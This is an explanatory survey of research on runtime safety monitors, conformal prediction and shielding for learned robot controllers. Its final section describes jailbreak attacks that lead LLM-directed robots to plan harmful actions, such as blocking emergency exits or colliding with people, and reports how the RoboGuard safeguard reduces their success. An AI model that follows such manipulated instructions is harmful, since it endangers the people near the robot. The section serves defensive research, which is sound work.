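The table compares each monitor's output with whether the system stayed safe. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. A negative CCE means the monitor was underconfident at every level. Of the combinations, only logistic regression and the Bayesian method need data recorded from both monitors together.

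| Method | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: discrimination | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Product squared | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
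| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian method | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

On Mountain Car, the product was clearly better than either monitor alone. On the underwater vehicle, it was less overconfident than the state monitor but hardly better at distinguishing safe moments from unsafe ones. In both tests, the product overstated the chance of safety by up to about 18 percentage points, which is a large error for a safety monitor.

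The researchers then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product stopped being overconfident, but its expected error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. On Mountain Car, the product's overconfidence barely changed. The motion monitor's outputs had become more conservative on average but less conservative above 0.9. The researchers suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

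When the assumptions were violated, safety usually failed too. The car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%. This is partly because the scenarios, a steeper hill and a stuck fin, violate an assumption by making the task harder. Even so, the 18% makes the theoretical guarantee weak. Together with the product's measured error of 0.09 for the assumptions, it puts the bound for Mountain Car at 0.27 or more, about twice the measured error of 0.13.

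### Detecting unfamiliar input

Penn researchers also worked on alarms for unfamiliar input. In the DARPA project, they were developing tools to identify the statistical assumptions behind a learned component and generate suitable tests for data shift, a change in the data between training and operation. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) addressed a harder version of the problem, in which each camera image looks normal but the sequence does not, for example when a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture or a car starts to skid.

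CODiT trains a network to identify how short clips of normal driving have been altered, for example by reversing, shuffling or speeding them up. The network tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar clips, so CODiT compares the network's error on a new clip with its errors on recorded normal clips. If 4 of 99 recorded errors are at least as large, the clip gets a score of $(4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05$. CODiT combines the scores from several random alterations of the clip and raises an alarm when the result falls below a chosen threshold.

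In a driving simulator, the researchers trained CODiT on clear daytime weather and tested it on other conditions. It scored 0.997 for fog, 0.989 for night and 0.967 for snow on the discrimination scale used above. One of the three other detectors tested scored slightly higher on snow, at 0.975.

The threshold limits false alarms on familiar data but gives no guarantee about missed alarms, which are more dangerous. The limit applies to each clip separately, so a detector that checks ten clips a second with a 5% threshold could raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

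In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) point out that overcautious medical monitors have caused alarm fatigue and endangered patients. They also object that switching off a learned component leaves a vehicle without a decision when no human is there to help. They propose monitoring safety directly and, where possible, repairing the input. One of their methods corrects images in a sequence of steps, such as removing noise, to bring them closer to the training data. It partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers, but the tests did not involve vehicles.

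### Predicting violations with conformal prediction

The DARPA project also included online reachability, which approximates the set of states a vehicle could reach next so that the vehicle can replan its mission. Penn Engineering planned to approximate this calculation with a neural network to save onboard computing power. The network's approximation can be wrong, so the method also needs a bound on that error.

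Conformal prediction, the method of sorting recorded errors described earlier, provides such bounds for any predictor. With $k$ recorded errors and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, the bound $C$ is the error at position

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error from the same source exceeds $C$ with probability at most $\delta$.

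*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022), by Pappas and three researchers at the University of Southern California, applies this to predicted trajectories. It expresses a safety requirement as a margin that is positive when the system meets the requirement. For a simulated F-16 fighter that must stay above 750 metres, the margin is its lowest altitude over the next two seconds minus 750. A neural network predicts the altitude, and the recorded errors show how far it tends to overstate the margin. The monitor gives an all-clear only if the predicted margin exceeds $C$. The chance that it gives an all-clear and the aircraft then drops too low is at most $\delta$.

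With 5,680 recorded flights and $\delta$ set to 5%, the error stayed within the bound in 96 of 100 test flights, and no flight that received an all-clear dropped too low. In a simulated car with a neural network trained to imitate a driver, 1 of 100 test runs violated the requirement after an all-clear.

A second version bounds the error at every future step, so it shows which part of a requirement is at risk. But it must divide the 5% among 200 steps, which requires at least 3,999 recorded flights.

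Both versions assume that the vehicle operates in the same conditions as the recordings, so their guarantees can fail when the surroundings become unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), by Lin, Dutta and colleagues including Sokolsky and Lee, removed this assumption. The team first showed why unfamiliarity is a poor warning sign. They trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the motion became very different from the training data, but the pole stayed safely upright.

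Their monitor predicts the next five steps of a vehicle's path and calculates the margin. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the permitted error rate after every step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. With their settings, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, each failure lowers the permitted failure rate by 0.0045, which makes the next bounds more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore balance one failure, which pushes the long-run success rate towards 90% in any conditions.

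This guarantee is an average over time. Over 200 steps, it means only that the bounds hold at least 79.5% of the time, and the failures may cluster at sharp corners, where a crash is most likely.

Wider bounds also cause more false alarms. To limit these, the researchers saved the stretches where the prediction had been poor, trained more predictors on them, and let the monitor choose among the predictors as the vehicle moved.

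One test used a simulated racing car with a controller from the earlier verification study and removed five of the car's 21 laser rays. Without the additional predictors, the monitor caught 56% of upcoming violations, no more than with ordinary conformal prediction. With the additional predictors, it caught 94%, on average 4.75 steps ahead, and about one alarm in four was false. At ten steps a second, the average warning came just under half a second ahead, enough time for the car to travel a little over a metre. On a simulated track with five other vehicles, the full monitor caught 98% of violations, but about four alarms in ten were false.

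These results depend on Lin and colleagues having given the monitor exact information about the map, the obstacles and the vehicle's state. The monitor kept this information when the controller lost five laser rays, but on a real vehicle the same fault could affect both.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside Penn, describes a monitor that works directly with camera images and so doesn't need an exact state. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far those numbers are from the ones for reference images. In one example, a robot's gripper is supposed to stay empty. The distances from pictures of an empty gripper are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the last exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers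 use conformal prediction to set such thresholds. The method relies on similar scenes producing similar numbers, which a pretrained network does not guarantee.

### Assurance cases that use runtime evidence

An assurance case divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers normally complete it before the system goes into service, but some evidence about a vehicle's surroundings is available only afterwards. Penn Engineering describes work on argument patterns for learned components and on ways to evaluate this evidence during operation, but reports no test results for either.

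CoCo's monitors could supply some of that evidence. For the underwater vehicle, the main claim might be that it will stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline. One supporting claim is that the vehicle will do so if the assumptions hold, which the proof establishes once. The other is that the assumptions hold now, and the evidence for that changes with every sensor reading. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes generating monitors from the formally stated safety properties, which would link the monitors' evidence more closely to the proof.

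The position paper behind CoCo describes two remaining problems. The confidence value concerns the assumptions up to the present, while a safety claim is about the future. A low value also doesn't identify the cause, which matters because murky water calls for a different response from a stuck fin. Ruchkin and colleagues expect the separate monitors to help with the second problem, because an engineer can trace a drop in the combined confidence to the assumption that caused it.

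## How does a shield keep a robot's learned policy safe?

A shield simulates the action that a learned policy proposes before the robot takes it. If a backup policy could not bring the robot to safety after that action, the shield replaces the action. The learned policy does not have to be proven safe. In simulated tests where the unshielded policy often crashed, Penn's shields kept robots safe, though sometimes only by stopping them permanently.

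### What a reward leaves open

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, but a policy with a high average can still crash in situations it rarely met in training. A penalty for crashing discourages crashes but doesn't rule them out. In *MAMPS*, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) trained simulated robots with a penalty for every collision. With four robots and four obstacles, a robot still avoided collisions in less than half of its runs.

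It is also hard to write a reward that describes the task correctly. Suppose a robot should visit point A, then point B, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The user has to decide how many points each part is worth, and with a poor choice the robot may learn to neglect one of them. SPECTRL, the language from Penn's DARPA project, takes over this step. As *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) explains, the user writes the task in a form of temporal logic, a notation for what must happen, in what order, and what must hold all the while:

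$$(\text{achieve reach } A;\ \text{achieve reach } B)\ \text{ensuring avoid } O$$

A compiler turns this into a task monitor, a small program that tracks which parts the robot has completed. The policy receives the monitor's state as input, because the right move at a given spot depends on whether the robot has already been to A. The monitor also gives each part a score, which is positive if the robot succeeded. If coming within one metre of A counts as reaching it, a robot that gets within 0.3 metres scores 0.7. The reward for a completed run is the lowest of these scores, so a robot can't make up for hitting the obstacle by getting very close to B. Unfinished runs get partial credit for progress, since a robot that never completes the task would otherwise have little to learn from.

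Penn Engineering gives SPECTRL a success rate of at least 94%, and the paper gives at least 97%, but both figures are frequencies from simulated runs, not guarantees. At 94%, six runs in 100 fail, and the rate doesn't distinguish a collision from a missed target. On two tasks, only four of five training runs produced a policy with a success rate close to 100%. The rates also apply only to the conditions simulated. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a later method, DiRL, which learns a separate policy for each subtask and searches for the sequence most likely to succeed. DiRL did significantly better than SPECTRL, but it also only maximises the probability of success.

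### From Simplex to model predictive shielding

Shielding goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running system. A new, complex controller stays in charge only while a simpler, trusted one could still take over safely. If $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $f$ the function that gives the next state, and $X_{\text{inv}}$ an invariant set of the backup policy that contains only safe states, the rule is

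$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(x) = \begin{cases} \hat\pi(x) & \text{if } f(x, \hat\pi(x)) \in X_{\text{inv}} \\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Engineers then have to verify only the backup policy, which can be simple because it doesn't have to perform the task. But finding a large invariant set in advance can take time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the robot must cope with new surroundings, those variables have to include the positions of the obstacles, which makes the computation even longer.

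*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids most of this work by checking only the state the robot is about to enter. The shield simulates one step of the learned policy, followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the state after the learned step is recoverable, and the shield permits the action.

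For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. It chooses an action every tenth of a second. With an obstacle 1.3 metres ahead, the learned policy proposes keeping the same speed. That would leave 1.1 metres, so the shield permits it. Doing the same at the next step would leave 0.9 metres, so the shield brakes instead. If it keeps braking, the robot stops 0.1 metres short of the obstacle, but it can stop braking sooner if the learned policy proposes an action that leaves enough room to stop.

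The safety proof assumes that the robot starts in a recoverable state. The shield permits the learned action only if it has checked that the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise, the backup policy takes the next step along a path that leads to safety, so the next state is again recoverable. The robot therefore always stays in a recoverable state.

Bastani built the backup policy from a recovery policy that brings the robot to rest and a second controller that keeps it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network with no proof that it works. If it performs poorly, fewer states are recoverable and the robot becomes more cautious, but the safety argument still holds.

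Bastani tested the shield on the cart-pole, a simulated cart that balances an upright pole. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. Without the shield, the learned policy was safe over the 200 steps for which it had trained, but almost never over 1,000 steps. The shielded policy was always safe over 1,000 steps. The proof assumes that the robot's motion has no random element, that the equations describing it are exact and that the robot perceives obstacles correctly.

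### Random disturbances and several robots

Wind, friction and modelling errors make a robot's motion differ from what the original shield predicts. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) found that under random disturbances the original shield was only slightly safer than no shield. Their version simulates the backup controller many times and draws a box around the simulated states at each future step. It permits the learned action if every box lies within the safe region and the last box lies within the invariant set.

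This robust shield kept every run safe in three simulated environments. In the hardest, where a vehicle had to steer around obstacles, the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20%. But the paper's formula requires about 17,900 simulations to compute the boxes for four state variables, with both the risk outside a box and the chance of a faulty box set at 5%. The researchers therefore computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them. They acknowledge that this shortcut and another, for estimating the invariant set, break the theoretical guarantee.

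If a shield treats a group of robots as one large robot, a single robot in danger forces all of them to brake. Zhang and colleagues instead use the backup policy only for the robots that need it. Their algorithm first assumes that every robot follows its learned policy, then switches any that could not recover and checks again, because a robot that brakes may now be in another's way. If this process gets stuck, all of the robots switch.

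Across 500 simulated runs in each setting, both the selective method and the cruder shield prevented every collision, but the selective method often got about ten times as many robots to their goals. It came close to the unshielded policy with three robots but fell well behind with four, probably because the robots got in each other's way more often.

### Statistical model predictive shielding

Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, found a much cheaper check for random disturbances. They stopped estimating where the robot might go and only counted whether it recovered. At every step the shield does the following:

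1. It draws a random sequence of disturbances.
2. It simulates one step of the learned policy and up to $N$ steps of the backup policy under those disturbances.
3. It repeats this $K$ times, with new disturbances each time.
4. If the robot reaches the invariant set safely in all $K$ simulations, the shield permits the learned action. After a single failure it uses the backup policy.

The number of simulations depends on two tolerances. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerated risk that the robot can't recover, and $\delta$ the chance that the check wrongly approves an action with a higher risk. If the true risk is at least $\varepsilon$, one simulation succeeds with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and all $K$ succeed with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. Setting this to be no more than $\delta$ gives

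$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-\varepsilon))} \right\rceil$$

The shield needs 59 simulations when both tolerances are 0.05 and 459 when both are 0.01. The paper states that its experiments used 59 simulations with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.95$. The 0.95 must be a misprint for 0.05, since the formula gives a single simulation at 0.95.

These tolerances apply to one step. To keep the total risk over an unlimited run below $\varepsilon$, the shield must divide it among infinitely many steps. The paper allots step $t$, counted from zero, the share

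$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}$$

and divides $\delta$ in the same way. The shares add up to $\varepsilon$ because the sum of $1/t^2$ over all positive whole numbers is $\pi^2/6$. With a total of 0.05 for each tolerance, the first step needs 114 simulations. The hundredth step needs about 4.2 million, which no robot could run between two actions. Bastani and colleagues therefore expect practical versions to keep the tolerances constant and promise safety only per step. At 5% per step, the permitted risks add up to 100% after 20 steps, so the theory gives no useful limit for a run of 200.

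The guarantee also needs an invariant set that survives disturbances. Near a resting point, a linear controller shrinks the robot's deviation to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its size at each step, while disturbances and the error of the linear approximation add at most $\Delta$. A ball of radius $r$ around the resting point is invariant if

$$\alpha r + \Delta \le r$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the radius must be at least 0.05. It can't be arbitrarily large, because the approximation error grows with the square of the radius and the whole ball must be safe. The calculation requires smooth dynamics and bounded disturbances.

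The table gives the average computing time per step on the cart-pole. The times for the robust shield are estimates for a version without the shortcuts.

| $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Simulations, statistical shield | Statistical shield | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 | 0.15 s | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958.37 s |

Even 0.39 seconds would be too long for a vehicle like Penn's racing car, which steers every 0.1 seconds. But the simulations are independent, so an engineer could run them in parallel.

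### Bicycles, cheetahs and ants

Bastani and colleagues ran each cart-pole and bicycle test 100 times, and the shielded policy was safe every time. By the reasoning behind the formula above, 100 safe runs rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. The bicycle, a simple steered vehicle, had to pass two obstacles on the way to its target. Without a shield, it was safe for most of each run but always had an accident at some point. The shielded bicycle stopped permanently in about half the runs, probably because an obstacle blocked its way.

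The researchers then made the tasks harder without retraining the policies. They increased the radius of the bicycle's obstacles from 0.05 to 0.2, extended the cart-pole runs to 1,000 steps and added Gaussian noise to both. The shielded policies remained safe, but the bicycle almost always stood still, and the cart eventually did nothing but balance its pole. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't cover these tests.

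In another test, the bicycle drove down a hallway using LiDAR, and the shield ensured that it could always stop within the area the sensor could see. The bicycle again stayed safe, even with a higher top speed. However, the rule relies on accurate distance measurements. A reflected ray like those that crashed the racing car would make the visible area look larger than it is, so the shield might allow too high a speed.

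The simulated animals were a half-cheetah, which had to run without letting its head drop too low, and a four-legged "ant" that had to avoid an obstacle. The half-cheetah's learned policy was sometimes unsafe even in its training environment. The researchers had no explicit equations for either animal, so they estimated the invariant set by sampling. This let the method run on more complex bodies, but without its guarantee.

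None of Penn's four shielding papers reports a test on a physical robot. Differences between simulation and the real world would affect a shield directly, since it uses its model to decide which actions to permit.

### Are shields too cautious?

A robot that stops permanently is safe, but it can't complete a delivery. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper from the University of Texas at Austin, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues trace this problem to the backup policy, which is designed only to bring the robot to the nearest safe resting point. The robot therefore brakes in front of an obstacle even when driving around it would be just as safe. During training, this also keeps the learned policy from getting the experience it would need to find a way around.

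Their dynamic shield keeps Bastani's test for recoverable states but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner looks five steps ahead, considers only paths on which every state is recoverable, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. If it finds no such path, the ordinary backup policy takes over. The learned policy trains on the planner's choices and receives a large penalty whenever it triggers the shield, so it gradually learns to avoid doing so.

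On 13 simulated tasks, the dynamic shield intervened 76% less often than the ordinary one, and the policies earned 29% more reward. The benefit varied a lot between tasks. In one, the robot had to reach a goal through gaps in two thick rotating walls. The ordinary shield intervened about 240 times per run and the robot rarely got past the first wall, while the dynamic shield intervened 24 times. For a two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, the ordinary shield intervened 145 times per run and the dynamic shield 105 times.

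This answers the objection well when the robot has an exact model. The method requires an exact model with no randomness, and the planner, running in unoptimised code, took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe the same tension across the wider field, where the model's accuracy and the computation it needs both affect what kind of guarantee is possible.

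A robot could also ask a person for help instead of stopping. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that robots that ask too readily can overwhelm their operators and cause delays. It recommends safeguards that predict a failure and steer away from it, as the dynamic shield does for simple vehicles.

### Robots directed by language models

Some newer robots use a large language model to turn instructions in ordinary language into a plan. Penn researchers have shown that people can get these robots to act harmfully. A shield that simulates motion offers little protection, because the harm may lie in the purpose of a movement. Parking in front of a door is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the door is an emergency exit and the building is on fire.

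Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a safeguard called RoboGuard for this problem, partly with DARPA money. Pappas, from the earlier DARPA project, is a co-author. RoboGuard checks plans in two stages. In the first, a separate language model receives general rules such as "do not harm people", a description of what the robot can do, and the robot's current map of places and objects. It never sees the user's instructions, which makes it much harder for a user to manipulate. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies to the map and writes the result in temporal logic. If a person is standing in region 3, for example, it might write

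$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 3})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not".

The second stage, which uses no language model, translates the robot's plan into the same logic and checks it against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot gets a plan that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever plan the first language model proposed, but the proof can't establish that the constraints are the right ones.

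The researchers tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and entering a hazardous area, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. Without RoboGuard, the robot's planner, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused nearly all harmful requests that were stated plainly. Under the most effective attack it accepted 92.3% of the harmful tasks, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks.

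The failures came from the first stage, when the language model missed a constraint. In some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, removing the step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Unlike Penn's shields for learned policies, RoboGuard has run on a physical robot, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal. Under attack, the robot accepted all 35 harmful tasks without RoboGuard and none with it. Thirty-five attempts are too few to establish a lower failure rate than in simulation, since a true rate of 2.3% would produce no failures about 44% of the time. In one test, the robot was told to find a person and collide with them. Its map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away from them.

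RoboGuard therefore depends on an accurate map, much as the earlier shields depend on accurate distances. Its logic describes actions such as going to a region, not speeds and braking distances, so a fast robot would also need a shield for its motion. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that strong guarantees often require separating safety from capability, as Simplex did with its two controllers. RoboGuard achieves this separation for its check but not for its constraints, which still depend on how well a language model interprets the situation. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* considers this an open problem because a safeguard for a robot that can do many things in many places may need to recognize an equally broad range of dangers.
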